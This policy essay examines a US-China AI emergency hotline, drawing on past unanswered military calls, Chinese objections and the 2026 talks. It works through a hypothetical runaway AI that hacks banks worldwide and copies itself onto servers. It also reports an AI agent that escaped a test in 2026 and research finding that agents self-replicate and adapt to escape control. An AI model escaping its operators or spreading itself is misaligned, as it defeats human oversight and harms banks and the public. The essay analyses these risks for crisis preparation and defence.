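In 2001 the delay was shorter. On Sunday 1 April a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador and a retired admiral, told The Wire China (2026) that the foreign ministry was not accepting calls when he tried it that day. At about nine in the evening, the ministry suddenly said it needed to see him right away. His explanation was that Chinese officials like to have "a pretty good game plan together" before they start talking to anybody. Their plan was to make three accusations, including that the American plane had rammed theirs, and to demand an apology and reparations. The two sides then spent two days arguing about who was at fault.

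Some of that delay was bad timing. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) reported that Chinese government offices were essentially closed on Sundays. A duty roster would solve that problem, but it would not have given the officials a position to present or ensured that the American message reached the top intact. An aide to Jiang had earlier warned Prueher that the foreign ministry would not always present the ambassador's views to the president as Prueher wanted. The aide named two people close to Jiang who could carry a message instead, and Prueher used them during the crisis. An AI warning would be more technical than anything Prueher had to convey, so it would probably be distorted more as officials passed it on.

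The balloon incident is the closest of the three to an AI accident. Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had drifted off course, which would make it a machine that went where nobody intended. Washington said it was spying. Within hours of the shootdown on Saturday 4 February, Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. According to Fortune, the ministry later said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had seriously violated international norms. Freeman and McFarland note that the Americans had thought the link was for precisely this kind of event.

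The seven cases are limited evidence. Critics collect failures and governments rarely publicise calls that went smoothly, so outsiders do not know how many calls succeeded. Two of the cases did not test a hotline, since Prueher rang a ministry and the sailors in 2016 used a radio. None of the unanswered calls led to fighting. But Beijing regarded the United States as the offender in all six failures and feared for its own safety in the one success, a contrast that is hard to put down to chance even with so few cases.

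People outside both governments also contributed to the 2020 call. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Pentagon learned from unofficial meetings of retired officers and scholars from the two countries how worried the Chinese military was. Without these meetings, Milley might not have known there was a reason to call.

### Beijing's reasons

Freeman and McFarland sum up the Chinese objection as "seatbelts for speeders". Drivers who feel protected may drive faster, and American commanders who could count on a quick call to smooth over any collision might send ships and aircraft closer to China more often. Fortune describes a related suspicion among Chinese leaders, that Americans want a hotline so they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. On this view, refusing a call is part of how China penalizes a provocation, and guaranteeing an answer would remove that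 penalty.

These are American summaries of Chinese thinking, but Tang Jiaxuan made nearly the same argument in a memoir that The Wire China quotes. The 2001 collision "seemed accidental, but actually it had a certain inevitability to it", Tang wrote, because the United States had never stopped flying reconnaissance along the edge of China's waters. From the second half of 2000 the flights became more frequent and came closer, and Washington ignored China's protests. If Tang was right, the way to prevent the crisis was to stop the flights, and it did not matter how quickly the foreign ministry answered the telephone. A commentary in China-US Focus contrasts an American priority on managing crises with a Chinese focus on preventing them.

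Other Chinese arguments rest on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University contends that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not America's military equal, so it cannot safely be as open as the United States in building such mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and is highly secretive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) reports that Chinese officials reason the same way, saying that transparency would expose their forces' weaknesses to a stronger opponent. This argument should weaken as the Chinese military catches up, though Beijing may be slow to drop it.

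Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and that a leader who talks too soon may give that leverage away. Chinese diplomats would be unlikely to give this reason for not answering a call.

The seatbelt argument is logically sound, but the effect it describes is probably small. Washington flies surveillance missions to gather intelligence and to assert a right to use international airspace, and it kept flying them when Beijing was refusing to talk. If unanswered calls were a real deterrent, the flights should have decreased. Refusing a call does give Beijing an easy way to express anger, as Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon official responsible for Asia, complained to the Senate in 2023. This works because Washington visibly wants the calls, so American officials who plead for more hotlines also make withholding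 them more effective.

Freeman and McFarland also offer an explanation based on the Chinese system, in which they say information is meant to flow down, not up, and few people below the top can make decisions. A junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have consulted and settled on a response, which may take days. This explanation fits Sedney's staffers and Prueher's silent Sunday well, and it would apply however reasonable the American message was.

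### The record of the maritime talks

Supporters reply that China has kept up some contacts for decades. Their best example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries signed in January 1998. Under it, officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including how well each side has followed a set of rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren treat it as a precedent for talks on AI.

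The two militaries were still meeting almost 29 years later. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) records a round in Honolulu in November 2025. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the officers met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they agreed on topics for 2027.

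The meetings have been interrupted. A round planned for December 2020 fell through, and each side blamed the other. In August 2022 China suspended the meetings in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. In November 2023, after a break of well over a year, Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military contacts. Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reports that officers held two sets of meetings over the following two months. The United States has cut contacts too. It suspended military ties after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise.

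One episode supports the view that low-level, narrow talks are more durable than high-level ones. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in military talks in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). But the maritime officers still held their annual conference that month.

The achievements of the maritime talks are harder to judge. The talks had been running for three years when the Hainan collision happened, and they neither prevented it nor visibly shortened the standoff. Officials on both sides have called the rules for encounters effective, but the Pentagon publicised at least nine unsafe encounters between March and May 2020 alone. The officials could still be right, since nobody knows how many dangerous encounters there would have been without the rules.

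The talks also differ from a hotline in that the officers review incidents weeks or months afterwards, at a meeting both governments have approved. They are decent evidence that the AI dialogue could last if it stays routine enough, but much weaker evidence that the AI channel would work, because someone in Beijing would need to act on an alarming message before the leadership had approved anything.

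### The military memorandum of 2026

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that at the September 2026 summit the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

This followed almost a year of preparation. In autumn 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the two countries would set up channels between their militaries. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual, unlikely to have any practical effect. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, raised the subject again in Washington that December, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. By July 2026 Smith was saying that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", as Stars and Stripes (2026)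 reported. But he was speaking at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the Chinese army's anniversary, where complaints would have been out of place. A month earlier, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *US China Report 2026* (2026) had called the existing crisis mechanisms insufficient.

The militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Xinhua, Chen Xi, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, said ten days later that the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation, but he did not mention a signature. In mid-November, Profile (2026), a Russian magazine, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the two sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The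 next day, Global Times described the two militaries' recent contacts without mentioning a signing, and there is no report of one as of early December.

According to Profile, the Post's anonymous sources blamed the slow progress on disagreements inside the US administration. If this second-hand account is right, Beijing is not the only obstacle. In Shenzhen, Xi publicly called for crisis communication mechanisms, and a Chinese military commentator, Song Zhongping, told Global Times that hotlines between the two militaries would help keep the peace. Such statements show that favouring hotlines is acceptable in China, but they are weaker evidence of how Beijing would act in a crisis, because it has often been willing to negotiate a line that it later did not use.

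Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum, so its value can only be guessed at. A general promise to communicate would add little. The two militaries agreed in 2014 to notify each other voluntarily of major military activities, and a 2015 annex was supposed to "improve and normalize" the use of the defence link in crises, but Wei turned down Austin's call eight years later. A memorandum that set a time limit for replies, or let a duty officer confirm that a message had arrived, would be a real change. The September texts also leave it unclear whether an accident with a military AI system would go through the AI channel or the military one, so each side might watch the wrong line when time is short.

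### Whether the record applies to AI

Most of the failed calls concerned either Taiwan or American forces operating near China, and some AI incidents would too. Ruhl's example was an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. Beijing would see this much as it saw the underwater drone of 2016, as an American machine that should not have been there. A message explaining that the software had failed would not address that complaint, and Beijing seems most likely not to reply.

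The situation would be different if an AI system threatened both countries, for example by breaking into banks in both. Beijing would gain from an early warning, and Washington would not be asking it to excuse a patrol. The 2020 call and the two navies' work against pirates suggest that Chinese officials will talk when their own security depends on what the Americans know. The Congressional Research Service notes that the navies have coordinated patrols in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, through a voluntary arrangement with other countries, and that their ships at least once coordinated a response to an attempted hijacking of a Chinese cargo ship off Oman.

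The pirates belonged to neither side, though, whereas a dangerous AI system would probably come from a company in one of the two countries. If an American company's model got into the computers of Chinese hospitals, Washington might describe this as a shared danger. Beijing might reply that the Americans had raced ahead despite every warning and that the accident was inevitable. Beijing would still want to know how to stop the model, so it would have more reason to listen than it had in 1999 or 2023. But even if the model endangered both countries, the two governments might not both see it that way in the first few hours.

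Whether a call is answered could depend as much on who runs the line as on the subject. Military channels have the worst record. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed in August that American and Chinese trade officials had spoken by telephone several times that summer, while Beijing was reluctant to reopen the crisis lines. If the economic officials who negotiated the AI channel also helped run it, there would be somewhat more reason for optimism, at least for incidents that did not involve armed force.

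China's slow chain of command would be a problem for almost any AI incident. A reply after 12 hours might be fine for a flaw that takes weeks to exploit, but useless for an intrusion that spreads overnight. Clinton and Austin each needed someone to talk to, whereas a written warning that lists the affected systems and how to protect them can be useful even if nobody replies. Freeman and McFarland, drawing on work by Ruhl, suggest a text line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior official could then confirm receipt without holding a conversation that only the leadership may approve, though someone would still have to report the bad news to the leadership.

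All seven cases also involve American attempts to reach China. The AI channel is supposed to work in both directions, and sending a warning may be harder for Chinese officials than receiving one. A duty officer can read an American message without asking anybody, but would probably need permission from China's top leaders to tell Washington that a Chinese AI system had escaped its operators' control. Those leaders would first have to agree on what to admit.

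## The doubt that a phone call could contain a runaway AI system

Even if someone in Beijing picked up at once, the call might achieve little. Kahn accepted that a hotline could keep an accident caused by AI from turning into a war, but doubted, in a passage headed "Phoning a friend ain't gonna help", that it would help anyone avoid or contain a loss of control. In Kahn's example, an AI system built in one country goes rogue, starts hacking banks around the world and copies itself onto servers in many countries, so nobody can easily shut it down without shutting down large parts of the internet. Kahn conceded that a warning might help the other country secure its financial infrastructure before too much damage was done.

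A government might send an alert to persuade the other side that an event is not an attack (reassurance), to tell the other side enough to protect itself (defence), or to get both governments to work together to find and stop the system everywhere (joint containment). Kahn's doubt is mostly about joint containment. It does not concern reassurance, and Kahn partly agrees with the hotline's supporters about defence.

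### The bank attack, hour by hour

Nobody has seen an attack like this, so the timings here are guesses. Suppose the system comes from an American company and Chinese banks are among its victims.

The first stage, in which the system leaves its developer's test computers and nobody notices, could easily be the longest. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), an OpenAI agent that escaped a test in 2026 roamed the internet for days before it broke into another company, and it was the victim who called the FBI.

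A Chinese bank might discover intruders in its accounts and, within the first hour, trace them to servers in the United States. Its staff would suspect criminals or the American government. If the developer of the AI system responsible has also noticed and told Washington, the most useful message is a short one saying that the system is American, that nobody in the government ordered the intrusion, and that details will follow. Reassuring Chinese officials is harder than it would be after a stray drone, because the damage continues while they read the message. They may well ask why the Americans don't shut the system down.

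Some experts think even an hour is optimistic. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals to combine a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI with a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks. The combination makes sense because if Chinese systems could strike back without a person's approval, they might do so before anyone had translated the American message.

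Over the next several hours, the Chinese authorities could protect the banks by telling them to repair the software flaw the system was using, freeze large transfers, cut payment networks off from the internet and store a clean copy of the accounts offline. Some of these steps would be expensive. Disconnecting payment networks would stop much of the country's commerce, and if the alarm were false, China would have caused itself some of the damage it feared from an attack. The authorities would therefore want specifics before acting, and Washington would have reasons to withhold most of them.

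| What the warning could contain | What China could do with it | Why Washington might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| The software flaw the system uses to get in | Repair or disconnect the affected machines | China could use the same flaw against American computers |
| Signs that a copy is present, such as the addresses it contacts | Search banks and data centres | The signs may show how American agencies monitor networks |
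| The computing power a copy needs | Decide which data centres to search first | The developer regards this as a trade secret |
| When the system escaped | Judge which records and backups are still sound | The date shows how long nobody noticed |
| Whether the developer can still stop it | Choose between waiting and cutting connections | A "no" is embarrassing and may cause panic |

A description of the flaw is the most valuable item and the hardest to share, because it could also be used to break into American banks that have not yet repaired their own systems. Washington might therefore send a vague warning first and the details a day later.

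By the end of the first day, China could be hunting for copies on its own territory. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so the obvious places to start are data centres that rent out AI chips, because data centre owners can see which customers are running large jobs. A smaller or slimmed-down system could run in many more places. The government could order Chinese data centres to stop suspicious jobs, but it would have no authority over those in Frankfurt or São Paulo.

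A message from Washington could not switch off a copy of the system, and Washington could not share a method for stopping it if nobody had one. A call between the two governments also could not commit a third country. Even the developer could do little about some models. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model, whether or not it has "escaped" in any dramatic sense. In September 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, examined the safety of open-weight releases.

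### How much time a warning buys

Supporters can reply that a warning is worth sending even if it doesn't end the crisis, because it gives defenders more time. How much this helps depends on how fast the system spreads. If, hypothetically, the number of copies doubled every six hours, a warning that arrived 12 hours sooner would leave defenders with a quarter as many copies to deal with.

By the same arithmetic, containing the system by deleting copies would be difficult. If half of all copies are in China and the Chinese authorities delete every one, the worldwide total recovers in six hours. If defenders everywhere delete 99 copies in every 100, it recovers in about 40 hours. These figures overstate the speed of recovery, because a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable machines or suitable chips. But they show why repairs are more useful than deletions. A bank that has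 closed the flaw is safe from that method of attack however many copies remain, whereas a deleted copy can be replaced from anywhere. Early warning therefore helps defence much more than it helps containment.

Banks have already used time in this way. After Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious software weaknesses, banks and other companies made urgent repairs, TechCentral reported. Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale and urged the financial sector to prepare, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. But conditions were favorable, because Anthropic still controlled its model and the banks were repairing flaws before an attack. They have not yet shown that they can do the same within hours, relying on a warning from a rival government.

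### Preparations before the call

A warning's usefulness depends on the recipient's ability to act on it, and most of that ability has to exist beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, considers what China should do before an AI emergency. The paper counts an event as an AI catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, so a successful attack on the world's banks would qualify.

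Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs of trouble, response, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from happening, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. A hotline would mostly be used in the third phase, after an emergency has begun.

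They mainly propose that Chinese regulators require every developer of frontier models to have a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a company says in advance how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what it will do then. For example, a company might commit to testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help and, if it can, to keeping the model off machines with open internet access until the company has better safeguards. The company would then make the hard decision before it had a finished product to sell.

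China already has pieces of such a system. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including for loss of control. Official guidelines issued the same year sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Such continuous monitoring could help people notice an incident sooner. But Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, so outsiders cannot tell how close those models are to Kahn's example.

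The paper also compares the deadlines for companies elsewhere to report incidents to their own authorities. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code sets two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. If copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many after 24 hours and about 4,000 times as many after 72. A theft from banks might not even trigger California's 24-hour rule, since it would not threaten lives. A government that relied on these deadlines, which were not designed with a hotline in mind, would often have nothing to send while a warning could still do the most good.

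Safety policies alone would not be enough. A warned government would also need legal power to disconnect a bank or stop a job in a data centre, staff at banks and data centres who answer at night, and accounts stored where an intruder cannot reach them. It would need the developer's help too, because the developer probably knows better than anyone how its system behaves and what might stop it. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, argues that only the AI companies can contain the risks they are creating, but that is an overstatement for an attack on banks, which can do a lot to protect themselves.

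Each country can make all of these preparations alone, and they would also be useful against ordinary criminals. They partly answer Kahn. A call would not contain the system on its own, but a country that had prepared could do far more with the same call than one that had not.

### Whether China takes the danger seriously

A government that thinks runaway AI is a fantasy, or an American ploy, will not prepare for it and may not trust a warning about it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether China is "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of human-level AI seriously, though Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts had long insisted it wasn't.

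During their April trip to China, Steve Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren spoke at two forums and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Among other things, they presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of a loss of control. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. However, their published account covers what they told their hosts in much more detail than what the hosts replied, and they had gone to make a case, so the trip is encouraging but thin evidence.

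In June the journalist Will Knight attended the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, which he covered in the Wired article *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. The sessions ranged from humanoid robots to recursive self-improvement, the idea that models could keep rewriting their own code to become more capable. Knight later said on a Wired podcast that safety had been a major theme and that people there shared Americans' worries about hackers misusing AI agents and about the agents running amok. Some Chinese researchers raised the possibility that fast, opaque AI systems used in financial trading could set off a sudden crash. Knight thought this sort of accident troubled people more than the idea of AI taking over.

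The most quoted line from the trip, that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", came from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who spoke at the conference. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) credited it to an MIT scientist, but readers who see it in a story about China's top experts could easily mistake it for a Chinese view.

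Knight's visit to Fudan University in Shanghai is more telling. A professor there studies whether AI agents will copy themselves to other computers, look for resources and adapt to escape control, and has found that they do with a little nudging. These agents are very nearly the system in Kahn's example. The professor wants to work on the problem with American researchers.

Senior Chinese scientists have said similar things under their own names. At the end of April, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, joined a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University reported that the experts on the panel agreed uncontrollable AI was plausible and not distant science fiction. Zeng added that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).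 MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, chose its quotations to show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample. But they do show that some people with official standing share the worry, since Xue and Zeng both help lead China's own AI safety institute.

Andrew Yao, another of its leaders, signed a declaration in London with Western scientists in the weeks before the Beijing conference. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state. They called for better protection of critical infrastructure and treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead, an order of priorities that suits a channel meant for defence.

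Official language in China has moved in the same direction as that of scientists. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese plan for AI safety standards. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and that it does not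 call for slowing down.

Other signals point the opposite way. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI without mentioning human extinction. Chen's first concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine, and cyber threats came second, as Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, describes. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that people in China regard the fear of losing control as a purely American problem. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

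Xu's doubt may not last long. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. And if a country's concern depends on having dangerous models of its own, China's should grow as its models improve.

The harshest American view is that a hotline is useless because Beijing is insincere. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommended a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Chinese state media have in turn accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire may be right about negotiations, where each side wants concessions, but even a cynical government in Beijing wants to be warned about an attack on Chinese banks.

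### Washington's own doubts

The American government has been at least as inconsistent. A former official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing responded coldly when the Biden administration first proposed talks on AI, and that the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely. By April 2026 the Trump administration had a standing effort to monitor risks that included runaway systems, according to a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that Kelly and colleagues cite. Trump still called talk of existential danger a conspiracy that September. But on 20 November he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and remarked of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His statement about guardrails supports the earlier aggregator report from Shenzhen. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which of these views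 the American government would hold on the day of a warning.

This doubt matters less for some alerts than for others. When an alert is meant to reassure, the recipient only has to accept that AI systems malfunction, which hardly anyone in either capital disputes. The arguments for that use are sound, though Beijing may still refuse to believe a particular excuse. Defence requires a little more, because both governments must take AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously, but they already do. Defence is probably the best use of the channel in Kahn's example if the sender notices early enough and is willing to share the details.

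Joint containment would require much more of both governments. Each would have to let the other learn how its companies' systems work, and might have to shut down valuable data centres at the other's request. They would also need a containment method that works, and help from every other country with copies of the system on its servers. Nothing either government has said in 2026 suggests that it is ready for this. A hotline could help them disconnect infected data centres at the same time, which would work better than acting one after the other. It could do so only if they had already agreed on a procedure.

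## How far the talks should go beyond a hotline

The September agreement paired the emergency line with a recurring dialogue, which is more contested. Hardly anyone objects to the two governments warning each other about accidents, but people disagree about what else officials should do in the talks. Some want them only to exchange warnings and testing tips, while others hope the talks will eventually produce rules.

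### Washington's terms

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American position on 10 November in a New York speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that the two countries' interests would not always align and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

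Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements needing careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He had been blunter in September, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" at the United Nations and then, on the morning of the Washington summit, posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

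The policy is mostly consistent, though the president can seem to be contradicting his Treasury secretary. The United States gives up little by sharing alerts and testing advice. If Chinese developers test their models better, Americans are safer too, and American companies remain free to build what they like. The administration also thinks the talks are possible because the United States is ahead. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead, and that Washington would put in American best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

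However, a lead in AI protects a country better against a rival's attack than against its own accidents. As long as American companies stay ahead, the most dangerous new abilities will usually appear first in American models, so Washington will have incidents to report more often than Beijing. Bessent also describes the talks partly as a way to spread American standards, which gives Chinese officials little reason to see them as a joint project.

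### Beijing's terms

Xi argued for much broader cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Associated Press' *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026), he said AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Just before the conference, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for early weather warnings.

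The best argument for this approach is that AI accidents will not stay in the two countries that build most frontier models. If a runaway system copies itself onto servers in Frankfurt or São Paulo, the German and Brazilian governments have to deal with it, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing doesn't include them. Governments with no frontier developers also have good reason to want a say in how carefully others test their models.

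So far, the new organisation is poorly placed to provide that. Roytburg points out that it includes no major Western democracy, and the offers Xi announced are mostly about access to AI, with little about limits on it. Xi also spoke of AI that is "secure and controllable", but Kimmel warns that the two governments can use such words differently, one to mean protecting users and the other to mean protecting home-grown technology from foreign threats.

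In Shenzhen, Xi asked for considerably less. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account mentions no shared rules or new institution. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fairly contrasts the two leaders' general outlooks, but Trump was rejecting global regulation while Xi was proposing bilateral coordination, so a single dialogue could satisfy both. They would clash if Beijing tried to take the dialogue's conclusions to the United Nations or its own organisation, because Washington would see this as the drift towards global governance that Kratsios ruled out in September.

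### Humans and military decisions

Only one government has vouched for the most substantial result that either side claimed for Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing at least two different commitments. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

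The broader promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower one would allow that if a person had ordered the operation. Armed forces almost always have a person give such an order anyway, so the narrower promise would change very little.

The Chinese readout does not confirm either version. Xinhua's Chinese-language account includes Xi's general sentence about human control but does not mention armed forces. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", listed with farm products and energy, a remark that the English version omits. The subject is also absent from Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day. In it, they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where a line on AI would have fit naturally.

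Bessent probably did not invent the agreement. Xi may have agreed to a point Trump raised, or Bessent may have taken Xi's general sentence as a promise about weapons. Beijing may also have preferred to keep military matters out of a friendly summary. But in November 2024 both governments included the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in their written accounts, so the silence this time is a reason for doubt. As of 28 November, neither side had still explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

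If the promise is real, it would complement the hotline, because a reassuring message only works if a person on the other side has the power to hold fire. The promise would not have prevented the near-interception of the Chinese ship in the spring, because people were involved at every stage and believed a false report.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute is a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuous talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI companies. It warns that useful talks could drift into an agreement that only honest parties would keep. It says finance ministries are especially prone to this because they like to leave summits with commitments and metrics.

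R Street offers two historical warnings. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The navies planned around the limits for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew and built freely, leaving the others with fleets designed around limits it no longer recognised.

This history supports R Street less well than it first appears to. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the treaty required two years' warning, so the limits held until the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty that let them build larger ships if countries outside it did, and by 1938 they had used that clause. The American navy was also weak because Congress had for years declined to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. And the 1922 treaty held Japan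 to three-fifths of American battleship tonnage for 14 years, a limit that is a large part of why Japanese naval officers hated it.

Two years' notice is very long in AI, where a frontier model loses its status within about one, so a country that left an agreement could gain a lot before the others reacted. But a company that had paused a training run and kept its chips could restart it fairly quickly, whereas a battleship took years to build.

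The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better warning, because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The convention had no inspectors, and the countries that complied did not expect the cheating. R Street argues that the problem is worse for AI, because the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers inside it) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a laboratory obeying a treaty would look just like one breaking it.

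The comparison needs two qualifications. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, for its own reasons, so joining the convention required little of it. Limits on AI would cost companies a great deal, so the temptation to cheat would be greater, which strengthens R Street's case. The second qualification weakens that case. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and kept to that story until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government that hides a programme will also hide its accidents, so the voluntary warnings R Street favours can fail in the same way as the treaties it opposes. The loss would be smaller, though, because a country that receives no warning has not disarmed in exchange for one.

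Computing power is AI's rough equivalent of naval tonnage, because frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. R Street also goes too far in saying that AI has no such equivalent. Kimmel describes a proposal under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. But chips are a worse measure than tonnage, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them.

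A promise made in 2015 may be a closer precedent than either treaty. During Xi's state visit that year, the two governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would have a similar flaw, because outsiders cannot see who made a decision or how carefully they made it.

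Neither government is currently close to doing what R Street warns against. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Kimmel expects the same attitude in AI, where Beijing could easily see a proposed limit as a covert way to keep it in second place.

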